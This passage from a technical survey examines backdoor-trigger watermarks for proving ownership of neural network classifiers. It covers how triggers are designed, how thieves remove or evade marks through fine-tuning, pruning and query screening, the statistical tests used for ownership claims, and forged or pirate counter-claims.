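The search, called differential evolution, starts with a population of random candidates. It computes each new candidate from three others as $P_0 + F(P_1 - P_2)$, where $F$ is a fixed weight, and keeps it if it scores higher than the candidate it would replace. For the key, the algorithm pairs each pixel with the nearest pixel in the other candidates before combining them. With random pairing, the search stalled at a score of about 0.89. The pixels of the evolved key moved towards the edges of the image, away from the object in the middle.

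The owner then trains a network from scratch on ordinary images and images with the pattern. The owner stores the pattern and can apply it to any suitable image. Guo and Potkonjak tested it on images that the network had never trained on:

| Dataset and pattern | Accuracy, unmarked → marked (%) | Trigger accuracy, unmarked → marked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, key | 94.13 → 93.49 | 1.08 → 93.67 |
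| CIFAR-10, logo | 94.13 → 93.76 | 1.27 → 93.49 |
| MNIST, key | 99.46 → 99.38 | 0.25 → 99.26 |

An unmarked CIFAR-10 network therefore gives the assigned label on about 1 percent of triggers, well below the 10 percent expected with random labels on meaningless images. The search used only one network, but the rate was also low on other architectures, averaging 1.15 percent across five newly trained networks of a different design. The evolved logo had about half the false-positive rate of Zhang and colleagues' logo, and the evolved key produced up to ten times fewer false positives than a key with randomly placed pixels.

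Guo and Potkonjak calculate that halving the rate of accidental matches makes 15 matches out of 20 more than 25,000 times less likely. The calculation assumes that each image is an independent trial. This is doubtful when the images share a pattern, because a pattern that causes a model to misclassify one image is likely to do the same with others.

They also fine-tuned marked networks on 1,000 held-out images. The evolved key lost 0.29 points of trigger accuracy, while an earlier key they had designed to be invisible lost 73.97. The new key has both stronger pixels and better positions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Both logos lost about one point, so the search reduced the logo's false positives without improving its resistance to fine-tuning.

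### A response that the main task does not need

Guo and Potkonjak describe the ability to recognise their patterns as "largely orthogonal" to the ability to classify objects, and conclude that this makes it harder to remove by fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues also treat recognising the triggers as separate from the main task, but conclude that a thief can therefore erase the mark without harming the model's performance on that task.

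Fine-tuning can either preserve or weaken the response to out-of-task triggers, depending on how much the thief changes the network. Ordinary photographs don't contradict the trigger labels, so the trigger response may survive if fine-tuning on them changes the network only slightly. Larger changes can damage both the trigger response and the main task. Further training on ordinary data then repairs the main task but doesn't restore the trigger response, which leaves the thief with an accurate model and a weakened watermark.

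The designers' own tests mostly cover small changes. Rouhani and colleagues fine-tuned at the last learning rate of the original training and still detected the mark after up to 200 passes through the data, or 20 for ImageNet. They reported only whether the test succeeded, and with such a lenient threshold a model can pass even after losing many triggers. For their overwriting test, they reported the counts. After a second DeepSigns mark was added, models averaged between 8.3 and 10.5 mismatches on the owner's 20 triggers, depending on the network. The test still detected every mark. The 80 percent rule that Chen and colleagues applied to IBM's triggers allows only 4 mismatches in 20, so all of these marks would have failed it.

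### Queries that give themselves away

A thief can also leave the watermark in place and screen the owner's queries. In *Have You Stolen My Model?*, Hitaj and Mancini (2018) tested five detectors that distinguish abstract trigger images from ordinary photographs. The detectors were 93 to 96 percent accurate, and Hitaj and Mancini estimate that fewer than 10 percent of the owner's triggers would get through. If the service gives random answers to the triggers it catches, the owner's score on the trigger set will be close to chance.

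Such screening also affects honest customers. A detector that is right 93 percent of the time misjudges 7 percent of ordinary queries if it errs equally often on triggers and ordinary queries. In *BlockDoor* (Puah, Ngo and colleagues, 2024), screening for out-of-distribution triggers cut trigger accuracy from 100 to 12 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 85.94 to 79.83 percent. The abstract gives a loss of less than one percent on ordinary images, but that figure applies only to screening for triggers made from adversarial examples.

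The screening also worked less well when the detector had no prior examples of the kind of image that the owner used as triggers. Trigger accuracy fell only to 83 percent, and accuracy on ordinary images was lower, at 77.88 percent. Puah and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs examples similar to the triggers to work well. An owner therefore has reason to keep the type of trigger secret as well as the images, although a thief can prepare for many types at once.

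## Trigger inputs from the model's own data

A thief who screens for unusual queries will find it hard to detect triggers that look like the images customers send. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines in-distribution triggers narrowly, as training images that the owner deliberately mislabels. Other designs alter the images slightly first. Either way, the network has already learned to classify such images, and changing its output on a few of them can also change its output on similar images from customers.

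### Frontier stitching

Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, choose triggers close to the decision boundary, where a small adjustment to the network is enough to change its answer. They start with a trained classifier and some correctly labelled images:

1. Alter each image $x$ with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the network's loss $J$:
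$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$
2. Sort the results. If the network classifies the original correctly but not the altered copy, the copy is a "true adversary". If it still classifies the copy correctly, the copy is a "false adversary".
3. Draw half of the trigger set from each group and give every image its correct label.
4. Fine-tune the network at a tenth of the original learning rate until it classifies all the triggers correctly.

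The last step moves the boundary just enough to put the true adversaries on the correct side. The false adversaries are already on the correct side, and training on them keeps the boundary from moving too far.

Watermarks rarely use correct labels. Adi and colleagues' Verify algorithm would reject this trigger set at its first check, because any accurate model should reproduce correct labels. Le Merrer and colleagues rely on the images being hard to classify. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, so an independent model should misclassify many of them.

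They tested the method on MNIST handwritten digits with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network, all at least 98.4 percent accurate before marking. Over 30 markings, the fully connected network lost an average of 0.4 points of accuracy with 20 triggers and 0.8 with 100. The recurrent network lost almost no accuracy. These averages exclude the hardest cases, because they discarded trigger sets that took 100 or more passes to learn (1,000 for the recurrent network).

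The false-positive rate depends on $\varepsilon$. At 0.025 and 0.1, some unmarked networks matched enough triggers to count as copies, presumably because they could still classify the barely altered digits correctly. At 0.5, none did. But 0.5 is half the range on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a digit altered that much hardly looks like ordinary data. The tests also did not cover networks trained on adversarial examples, which some developers use to make their networks harder to fool. Such a network might classify the triggers correctly without being a copy.

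Le Merrer and colleagues then attacked networks carrying 100 triggers. Their test allows 42 errors because they assumed an independent model would get each trigger right half the time. They ignored attacks that left the copy less than 95 percent accurate.

| Attack | Network | Triggers lost, of 100 | Mark detected (%) | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning 75% of weights | Convolutional | 3.6 | 100 | 98.3 |
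| Pruning 50% of weights | Recurrent | 59.9 | 0 | 98.7 |
| Compressing weight matrices by 75% | Fully connected | 48.4 | 7.7 | 95.3 |
| Training on 1,000 new adversarial images | Convolutional | 17.8 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Training on 1,000 new adversarial images | Recurrent | 37.4 | 88.4 | 98.9 |
| Training on 1,000 new adversarial images | Fully connected | 27.7 | 100 | 97.2 |

A thief could therefore erase the mark from the recurrent network by setting half its weights to zero, which would lower accuracy by about half a point. The experiments did not test fine-tuning on ordinary images, which is a more obvious attack.

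### The blind watermark

Li, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, aim for triggers that neither a person nor a detector can distinguish from ordinary images. They train two extra networks alongside the classifier. An encoder takes a training image and the owner's logo and produces a trigger, and a discriminator tries to tell triggers from originals. The encoder's loss adds up four penalties:

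- the pixel-by-pixel difference between the trigger and the original;
- the difference in visual structure, measured with a standard image-similarity index;
- the discriminator's success at recognising the trigger;
- the classifier's failure to give the trigger its assigned label.

The first three make the trigger resemble the original, while the fourth keeps some difference that the classifier can use. Li and colleagues make triggers from 1 percent of the training images and assign each a random label, so the classifier may train on a photograph labelled "cat" and a nearly identical one labelled "truck".

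Marking 15 networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 lowered their accuracy by up to 0.66 points on average. Marked networks matched more than 90 percent of the triggers, while unmarked networks matched 9 to 13 percent, about the rate expected by chance.

To test whether a thief could detect the triggers, Li and colleagues gave the thief a tenth of the training data and examples of each scheme's triggers. They scored the thief's detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary image, which is 0.5 for guessing. A simple detector scored about 0.5 on the blind watermark and above 0.94 on earlier schemes. A stronger detector, built from the early layers of an image classifier, scored 0.65 on the blind watermark and 0.98 on earlier schemes.

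Lee and colleagues built a different kind of detector by training one autoencoder per class on ordinary images only. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Theirs reconstruct ordinary images well and triggers badly, so a thief can detect triggers without having any examples of them. Triggers that look normal to a person can still differ measurably from normal data, and all 11 schemes they tested were vulnerable to this screening, including the blind watermark and frontier stitching.

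The encoder also makes triggers harder to forge. When Li and colleagues pasted Zhang and colleagues' "TEST" logo onto new images, a model marked with that logo gave the assigned label more than 91 percent of the time. The blind watermark has no reusable pattern, because its encoder alters each image differently. An outsider who trained an encoder with the same settings might still forge some triggers. In five training runs that differed only in their random seeds, triggers from one run usually failed on another run's classifier, but in one case they succeeded 68 percent of the time.

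The results on fine-tuning conflict. In Li and colleagues' tests, 100 passes over part of the test set left trigger accuracy between about 85 and 96 percent. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned for only 10 passes but added images from another dataset, labelled with the stolen model's answers, and trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 20 percent. Frontier stitching fell to 24 percent, below the 58 matches in 100 that its test requires. Triggers from outside the task did better, with 60 percent for Adi and colleagues' abstract images and 99 percent for Zhang and colleagues' unrelated images. On a road-sign dataset, however, frontier stitching kept 79 percent and the abstract images 51 percent.

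### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and survival?

Hu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that in-distribution triggers survive longer, but argue that this longer survival comes with lower accuracy. Their figures cited earlier come from a CIFAR-10 comparison of two schemes of each kind, with a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of unmarked models.

| Scheme | Triggers | Accuracy (%) | Detected after fine-tuning (%) | Detected after distillation (%) |
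|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | none | 94.6 | – | – |
| Adi and colleagues | abstract images | 94.1 | 20 | 20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | logos | 94.2 | 5 | 10 |
| Entangled watermarks (EWE) | in-distribution | 91.5 | 60 | 80 |
| MEA-Defender | in-distribution | 76.9 | 100 | 100 |

The comparison varies both the trigger images and the training method. EWE and MEA-Defender use ordinary-looking triggers, but they also train the network to process triggers and ordinary images with the same internal features. Their watermarks may survive because of this training rather than the images. Frontier stitching and the blind watermark lack this extra training, and in Lee and colleagues' tests they reduced accuracy only slightly (by 1.2 and 0.3 points on CIFAR-10) but faded quickly.

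The result also depends on how aggressively the thief fine-tunes the model. An earlier version of Hu and colleagues' paper, which reports the same figures for the first three schemes, gives the training details. The fine-tuning in the table began at a learning rate of about 0.05. It cut trigger accuracy for the abstract images to 15.7 percent and lowered the stolen model's accuracy by 3.8 points. In another attack, Hu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer and fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001. Trigger accuracy stayed at 98.7 percent, and the test identified every copy. Differences in learning rate may therefore explain much of the disagreement over whether abstract-image triggers survive fine-tuning.

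The trade-off disappears on Caltech-101, a third dataset in the earlier version. EWE lowered accuracy from 96.2 to 82.0 percent, and the test identified 75 percent of fine-tuned copies and 35 percent of distilled ones. Abstract images did not lower accuracy, and the test identified 75 percent of fine-tuned copies and 50 percent of distilled ones.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of labels matters. They rotated 250 CIFAR-10 images from a single class and gave them either one fixed wrong label or a random label each.

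| Labels | Accuracy (%) | Trigger accuracy (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 93.83 | 9.20 | – | – |
| One fixed wrong label | 82.52 | 95.47 | 10.13 | 46.53 |
| Random labels | 91.55 | 92.27 | 16.13 | 13.07 |

The fixed label lowered accuracy by 11.31 points. Each of CIFAR-10's ten classes makes up a tenth of the test set, so the network may have learned to mislabel the whole class that the triggers came from. Ngo and colleagues drew 200 triggers from all the classes and labelled every one "airplane". With most of the schemes they tested, the network kept nearly all its accuracy, and in most cases fixed labels survived fine-tuning better than varied ones. The large loss in Hu and colleagues' test therefore probably came from using a single class rather than from using a fixed label.

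### The capacity bound and its reach

Hu and colleagues turn their point about the limited capacity of a label into a formal bound. Let $\hat Y$ be the model's answer on a trigger, $Y_{\text{sem}}$ the image's true class and $Y_w$ the assigned label, which they take to be independent of the true class. The entropy $H(\hat Y)$ measures how uncertain the answer is, and is at most $\log C$ for $C$ classes. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. The bound takes two lines to prove:

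$$I(\hat Y; Y_w \mid Y_{\text{sem}}) \le H(\hat Y \mid Y_{\text{sem}}) = H(\hat Y) - I(\hat Y; Y_{\text{sem}})$$

$$\le \log C - I(\hat Y; Y_{\text{sem}})$$

The first inequality holds because an answer cannot give more information about the assigned label than the uncertainty that remains in the answer once the true class is known. With ten equally common classes, $\log_2 C$ is about 3.3 bits, and none of these bits can carry the watermark if the model always gives the true class.

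The bound is correct, but it does not imply that a watermark must noticeably reduce accuracy, because it applies to answers on the triggers and customers care about ordinary inputs. A network could misclassify 100 rare images as the owner wants and classify everything else correctly. On those images, $I(\hat Y; Y_{\text{sem}})$ would be low and the watermark could use the whole channel, yet overall accuracy would barely change. The bound rules out only a network that gives both the true class and an independent assigned label for the same image. Any larger loss comes from training on the triggers also changing the network's answers on similar images, and the bound does not predict how far this effect extends.

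The labelling test does not confirm the bound either. All 250 triggers belonged to one class, so $Y_{\text{sem}}$ was constant, $I(\hat Y; Y_{\text{sem}})$ was zero, and the bound allowed the watermark the full $\log C$. When every trigger was given the same label, $Y_w$ was also constant, so by this measure the watermark conveyed no information, even though the network matched the assigned label on 95 percent of the triggers.

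Frontier stitching falls outside the bound because its assigned labels are the true classes. *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (2023) avoids the loss of accuracy by adding a branch to the network. The branch responds only to inputs that carry a valid authentication code, and creating a code requires the owner's secret key. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid code, so the network answers them as usual. Hu and colleagues set such designs aside because they change the network's structure, and a thief who has the weights might find the branch and remove it.

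### Can a thief always erase out-of-distribution triggers?

In their other theoretical result, Hu and colleagues prove that if triggers never overlap with ordinary data, some internal representation of the inputs is as informative as possible about the ordinary task but contains no information about the trigger labels. The proof in the earlier version constructs such a representation by adding a perfect trigger detector to the best representation for the ordinary task and outputting zero whenever it detects a trigger.

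This proves that a good network without the mark exists, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning will find it. Equally good representations that keep the mark also exist, because ordinary inputs don't constrain what the network does with triggers. The construction is closer to query screening, where the hard part is building the detector.

*ChainMarks* (2025), whose triggers are noise-like images derived from hash values, argues the opposite, much as Guo and Potkonjak do: fine-tuning on the task should not change the network's response to noise. Some of Ngo and colleagues' results support this. After fine-tuning had weakened a mark, they retrained the network on its original training data without the triggers. Trigger accuracy recovered most clearly for unrelated images and least for photographs with text added, where it sometimes fell further. They suspect that these photographs share too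 many features with the training data for the mark to be unaffected by further training.

Neither argument is enough to predict how long a given mark will last, since that also depends on the training method and the attack. In-distribution triggers protect against simple screening more reliably than they make a mark last.

### Reading more than the label

Hu and colleagues' remedy, TOPMark, leaves the top answer alone and puts the mark in the probabilities of the other classes. The owner alters some training images, for instance by rotating them, and assigns each trigger a 0 or a 1. To read the mark from a model's output, the judge

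1. sets aside the class that the model gives as its main answer;
2. splits the other classes into two groups using the owner's secret key;
3. averages the probabilities in each group and reads 0 or 1 according to which average is higher.

A marked network can still label a rotated dog "dog" while giving one group of wrong classes slightly more probability than the other. The reading rule has no adjustable parameters, so a dishonest accuser cannot train it to find a mark in someone else's model. Hu and colleagues report that TOPMark identified an average of 99.5 percent of stolen copies across their attacks and lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

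The suspect service has to return probabilities as well as a label. The main results use the full list of probabilities, but the top three were enough in a test of shorter lists. Longer lists are safer because averaging cancels out some of the noise that a thief might add, and a list of three leaves only two probabilities to average after step 1.

A thief also controls the interface and can return only the label. Or the thief can keep the top answer and replace the other probabilities with those of a different network, which leaves accuracy unchanged. In the earlier version, which reads the mark similarly from the network's raw class scores, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a query-only test cannot stop this substitution. They would require the suspect to reveal the model's computational graph, the sequence of operations that produces its output, but a thief is unlikely to do that voluntarily.

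## Statistical tests for claiming ownership

A suspect model that matches 8 of 20 triggers passes the DeepSigns test but fails the 80 percent rule that Chen and colleagues applied to IBM's triggers. To justify a threshold, the owner has to know how often an independent model would match that many triggers by chance.

### The binomial test

The calculation starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the evidence may contradict. Poursiami and colleagues assume that the suspect's developer obtained the model independently of the owner's secret key, from which the owner generates the triggers and labels. Suppose there are $K$ triggers and an independent model matches each one with probability $p_0$. If a match on one trigger doesn't affect the chance of a match on another, the number of matches $M$ follows a binomial distribution:

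$$\Pr(M = j) = \binom{K}{j}\, p_0^{\,j}\,(1-p_0)^{K-j}$$

The two powers give the probability of one particular pattern of $j$ matches and $K-j$ misses, and the binomial coefficient counts the possible patterns. The p-value is the probability of doing at least as well as the suspect did. For $m$ observed matches, it is

$$p = \sum_{j=m}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\, p_0^{\,j}\,(1-p_0)^{K-j}$$

Before the test, the owner or judge fixes a significance level $\alpha$, the highest false-positive rate they will accept. The claim succeeds if $p < \alpha$, so the smallest passing count is the smallest $m$ whose tail sum is below $\alpha$.

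With 100 triggers and a ten-class task, for example, $p_0$ is 0.1 and an independent model should match about 10 triggers. If the suspect model matches 20, $p$ is about 0.002. The ownership claim requires at least 19 matches at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 21 at $\alpha = 0.001$, so 20 matches are enough at the first level but one short at the second.

With 100 triggers and 1,000 classes, an independent model would match 0.1 triggers on average. A suspect that matches 24 has a p-value of about $7.4 \times 10^{-50}$. Adi and colleagues counted 24 matches on their transferred ImageNet model, but the p-value is not exact for that model because the output layer they restored had been trained on the trigger labels.

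When each query has many possible answers, a few matches can be enough to prove ownership. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) uses as a baseline *Chain & Hash*, a scheme for language models that assigns each of ten secret queries an answer from a list of 256. Two matches count as proof of ownership. If an unrelated model gave each assigned answer with probability 1/256, it would produce at least two matches about one time in 1,500.

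### Why random labels make the test exact

The main difficulty is finding $p_0$. The test is exact if the owner drew each label independently and uniformly from the $C$ classes.

We can see why by treating the suspect's answers as fixed. If the model answers "frog" on the first trigger, the owner's label for that trigger is also "frog" with probability $1/C$, and the same holds for any other answer. The labels are independent, so the matches are too. $M$ is therefore exactly binomial with $p_0 = 1/C$, however biased the model is and however similar the trigger images are. The argument requires that the owner drew the labels without looking at the suspect's answers, which a dated commitment can establish.

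Poursiami and colleagues checked their implementation by testing unmarked models, and models marked with other keys, against unrelated trigger sets. They ran 36,000 such trials on each of four datasets, with 50 triggers per set.

| Dataset | Classes | Matches needed, α = 0.01 | False positives, predicted / observed (%) | Matches needed, α = 0.001 | False positives, predicted / observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
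| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 11 | 0.935 / 0.925 | 14 | 0.029 / 0.014 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 11 | 0.935 / 0.966 | 14 | 0.029 / 0.042 |
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 26 | 7 | 0.291 / 0.281 | 8 | 0.061 / 0.067 |
| UCI-HAR (phone sensors) | 6 | 16 | 0.573 / 0.547 | 18 | 0.077 / 0.056 |

The predicted rates are below $\alpha$ because the number of matches must be a whole number. At the stricter level, the observed rates depend on very few events. The MNIST rate corresponds to about 5 false positives, while the theory predicts 10, a difference within the range of chance.

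Two common practices change $p_0$. When the triggers are ordinary photographs, the owner usually draws each trigger's label from the $C-1$ wrong classes. A correct answer then never matches the assigned label, and a wrong one matches with probability $1/(C-1)$, so $1/(C-1)$ is a safe value for $p_0$. DeepSigns discards some triggers after training, so the remaining labels are no longer uniformly distributed and $1/C$ only approximates $p_0$.

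The argument fails if all the triggers share one label. Suppose the owner labels 20 images "airplane" and an independent ten-class model puts all 20 in the same class. Even if the owner chose "airplane" at random, the model has a one in ten chance of matching every trigger. The binomial formula would put that chance at $10^{-20}$. The average number of matches is 2 whether the labels are shared or drawn independently, but with a shared label the model matches either all 20 triggers or none. A single random draw of the label can never produce a p-value below $1/C$, however many triggers the owner adds. Owners who use a shared label need separate evidence about how independent models respond to their triggers.

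### Assumed and measured match rates

Frontier stitching uses correct labels, so $1/C$ does not apply. Le Merrer and colleagues use 1/2 instead, assuming that each trigger lies so close to a decision boundary that only two classes are plausible. At a significance level of 0.05, their limit is 42 errors for 100 triggers and 6 for 20. Their algorithm accepts only error counts below the limit, so a suspect needs at least 59 matches out of 100. The count must be strictly below the limit because a model that guessed between two classes would make 41 or fewer errors 4.4 percent of the time, but 42 or fewer 6.7 percent of the time.

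The value 1/2 is a guess about how often independent models classify the altered images correctly. An independent model that classified 90 of the 100 images correctly would get a p-value of about $10^{-17}$, which would be strong evidence against the assumption of 1/2 but no evidence of copying. Le Merrer and colleagues found false positives at small perturbations, which shows that the assumption can fail.

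Guo and Potkonjak instead measure how often unmarked models give triggers the assigned label, and put that rate into the binomial formula. This is the natural choice for pattern triggers, but the measured rate is only an estimate. An owner who sees no matches in 100 trials can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 percent. *The Shape of Ownership* therefore replaces the measured rate with an upper limit of this kind, called a Clopper-Pearson bound, before setting its threshold of 22 matches in 100.

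That threshold is stricter than necessary because it also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. For a rate of 3 percent and $\alpha = 0.001$, Hoeffding's inequality gives 22 matches, whereas the exact binomial sum gives 10. The more serious concern is that the suspect model may not resemble the models the owner measured. Its match rate may be quite different if its developer trained it on different data or trained it to resist adversarial examples.

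### How many triggers are enough

Adi and colleagues looked for the smallest trigger set that an accuser without a genuine mark would pass with probability at most $2^{-n}$, where passing means matching at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the triggers. They cite Hoeffding's inequality and print the condition

$$K > \frac{n \ln 2}{\frac{1}{C} + \varepsilon - 1}$$

This must be an error. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the denominator is $-0.8$, so the bound is negative and even an empty trigger set would satisfy it.

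The correct version takes a few lines. For $K$ independent matches with probability $1/C$ each, Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{M}{K} - \frac{1}{C} \ge t\right) \le e^{-2Kt^2}$$

To pass, the share of matches has to exceed its expected value by $t = 1 - \varepsilon - 1/C$, which must be positive. Requiring $e^{-2Kt^2} \le 2^{-n}$ and taking logarithms gives

$$K \ge \frac{n \ln 2}{2\left(1 - \varepsilon - \frac{1}{C}\right)^2}$$

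For $n = 40$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 10$, the right-hand side is 21.7, so 22 triggers are enough to keep the chance of an accidental pass below one in a trillion. Computing the exact binomial sum lowers this to 15. Reversing the sign in the printed formula would not correct it, because the reversed formula gives 35 triggers here, which is enough, but only 70 for a two-class task, where Hoeffding's inequality requires 87.

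The 100 triggers that Adi and colleagues used are therefore far more than they needed to rule out luck. The extra triggers help when a thief has damaged the watermark. If the owner wants a copy to pass with only 40 percent of its triggers intact, $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.6 and the bound for ten classes rises to 155. The number of queries is rarely a constraint, since Le Merrer and colleagues cite a price of \$0.10 per 1,000 classifications at Amazon in January 2018.

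### t-tests on a suspect's answers

Some owners use a t-test, which compares averages and measures the difference against the variation in the data. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, apply one to the watermark success rate, the share of triggers that produce the owner's target class when unprotected models would give another. They calculate the number of queries as

$$N = \frac{2\,(Z_{\alpha/2} + Z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

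Here $\beta$ is the acceptable rate of missed copies, the $Z$ values are the corresponding cut-off points of the normal distribution, and $d$ is the effect size. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, $\beta = 0.01$ and a success rate of 0.1, this gives 7,730 queries. Because $N$ grows with $1/d^2$, verifying weak marks appears to take a very large number of queries. For the weakest results on a 200-class bird dataset, their comparison lists 24,156 queries for MEA-Defender, 150,978 for EWE and 590 for *Neural Honeytrace*. These three figures omit the factor of 2 in the printed formula, which would double them.

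The formula also overestimates the number of queries needed. An effect size is a difference divided by a standard deviation, but Xu and colleagues use the success rate instead. If the labels were random among 200 classes, an independent model would match 0.5 percent of triggers, and a copy with a success rate of 10 percent would have an effect size of about 0.44. With that effect size, the formula gives about 400 queries. The exact binomial test needs only about 130 for the same two error rates, with a threshold of 6 matches. On a ten-class task with random labels, matching 10 percent of the triggers is no better than chance, so no number of queries would make that success rate evidence of copying.

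A t-test is more useful when the suspect service returns probabilities. *ArmSSL* (2026), a scheme for pretrained image encoders, sends each image twice, once clean and once with the trigger. A paired t-test then checks whether the trigger lowers the model's confidence by more than a margin $\tau$. Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard images. Without the margin, even a trivial drop would become statistically significant given enough pairs. A visible trigger might also lower the confidence of an independent model, so the owner has to set $\tau$ above the drop measured on such models.

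### Comparing groups of models

Queries that share a pattern trigger are not independent trials. Training many models and treating each one as a single observation avoids this problem.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2021), in *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks*, did this for networks that classify graphs, such as the structures of molecules. They trained 10 marked and 10 unmarked models and measured each one's trigger accuracy. On a dataset of chemical compounds, the unmarked models scored between 0.7 and 14.9 percent and the marked ones between 89.5 and 99.8. They compared the groups with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances:

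$$t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{s_a^2/n + s_b^2/n}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average scores of the two groups, $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ are their variances, and $n = 10$. The result was 45.82, which exceeds the critical value of 2.12 at the 5 percent level.

That result shows that the marking method works, but the test did not include a suspect model. To judge a suspect, Xu and colleagues use the same scores to set a threshold, here 53.5 percent, meant to keep both error rates below 0.0001. Ten models are too few to measure error rates that low, so the 0.0001 figure depends on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution far beyond the observed range.

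Bachina, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *GENIE*, found that this assumption failed for networks that predict missing links in a graph. They also rejected the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the scores, because every marked model outscored every unmarked one and they expected a meaningless p-value of 0. The exact p-value for two fully separated groups of ten is 1 in 184,756, which is small but usable. The researchers instead chose a smoothed bootstrap, which simulates new groups by repeatedly drawing from the observed scores and adding a little random noise, so it doesn't require a normal distribution.

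To set their threshold, they fit a smooth curve to each group's scores, draw five batches of a million simulated scores from the curves, and choose a value that separates the groups without error. If the true error rate were one in a million or more, the probability of seeing no errors in all five batches would be at most $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 percent. The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee applies to the fitted curves, which are based on 10 models per group. On one dataset, doubling the amount of smoothing raised the average threshold from 49 to 67 percent. With only four models per group, the threshold had a standard deviation of 21 points.

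### Many suspects and many keys

A significance level applies to one test. An owner who checks 100 innocent services at $\alpha = 0.01$ should expect one false match, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. The tests are related here because the owner uses the same triggers each time and independent models may make similar errors, but the correction remains valid.

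With random labels, the correction raises the threshold only a little. For 100 triggers and ten classes, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1 percent requires 19 matches for a single suspect and 26 for a thousand suspects. The earlier suspect with 20 matches would no longer be convincing if the owner had found it by searching through 50 services. The 24 matches with a thousand classes would still be convincing after any realistic number of searches.

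The correction matters more when p-values are only moderately small. Bachina and colleagues report 28 tests and acknowledge that this many call for a correction, but they omit it because they consider their p-values low enough. The Bonferroni correction would require each p-value to be below 0.0018, and one of theirs is 0.007. That result passes the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the positive ones. Bonferroni is safer for accusations, since every false accusation harms an innocent developer.

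Trying many keys against one suspect creates the same problem. In the ten-class example, an accuser who generated random trigger sets would need about 500 attempts to find one with 20 matches. Commitments alone don't prevent this, because an accuser could publish thousands of them in advance and later open only the best. A judge could count all of an accuser's commitments and correct for them, or demand a much smaller p-value. With a threshold of $2^{-40}$, a random search would take about a trillion attempts, though an accuser who designs the triggers deliberately can succeed with far fewer. The accuser also has to fix the number of queries beforehand, because someone who checks the p-value after every answer and stops at the first success has a probability of passing by chance that is higher than $\alpha$.

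### What a small p-value means

A p-value is the probability that an innocent model would match at least as many triggers as the suspect did, not the probability that the suspect is innocent. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 services, one of which is a copy, and accuses every service that matches at least 20 of 100 triggers on a ten-class task. Besides the copy, about two innocent services will also reach that threshold by chance, so most of the accusations will be false even though each has a p-value of 0.002 or less.

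If the p-value is still small enough after such corrections and the labels were random and secret, luck is no longer a reasonable explanation, and some information about the labels must have reached the suspect model. Copying is the obvious route, but the triggers might also have leaked into the suspect's training data, or both parties might have obtained the marked model from a third party.

The test does not show who copied whom. A thief who plants a second trigger set in a stolen model also gets a tiny p-value, so a judge still needs dated commitments or other records.

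A large p-value doesn't clear the suspect either, because fine-tuning or extraction can leave a copy without its mark.

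## False and competing ownership claims

The binomial test is exact if the accuser drew the trigger labels at random, but a judge sees only the finished trigger set. A dishonest accuser can choose inputs and labels that favour the claim, in one of three ways:

- Piracy: a thief plants a second trigger set in a stolen model and claims to own it.
- Forging after the fact: an accuser studies somebody else's finished model and builds a trigger set around its answers, without changing the model.
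- Claiming in advance: before the suspect model exists, an accuser commits to triggers that many independent models will answer as claimed.

Dated commitments stop piracy and forging if the real owner published one before anyone else had access to the model. They do not stop advance claims, because the accuser's commitment is older than the suspect's model. An accuser could use a single trigger set against every developer who later builds a model for the same task.

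Dated commitments also protect only the model owners who make them, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that had one. If a model has none, an accuser can forge a trigger set for it today, commit to that set, and hold the oldest commitment in the dispute.

### A second mark in a stolen model

A pirate can easily add their own watermark to a network that already carries an ordinary trigger set. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) marked networks for four image tasks with either Adi and colleagues' abstract images or Zhang and colleagues' pattern triggers. They then simulated a pirate who had the network and 5,000 of its original training images. After at most ten passes of further training, the networks gave the pirate's chosen labels to 93 to 98 percent of the pirate's abstract images and to all of the pirate's pattern triggers.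 Accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than 3 percentage points.

The owner's mark can lose more trigger accuracy than the pirate's. On handwritten digits and faces, adding a pirate's mark cut accuracy on the owner's abstract-image triggers to about 50 percent. Adi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning damages the newer mark more, which suggested a way to tell which mark came first. Li, Wenger and colleagues repeated that experiment and found the opposite. On three of the tasks, the pirate's mark kept an average trigger accuracy of 82 percent after fine-tuning, while the owner's kept 57 percent. A judge therefore needs dates to establish which mark is older.

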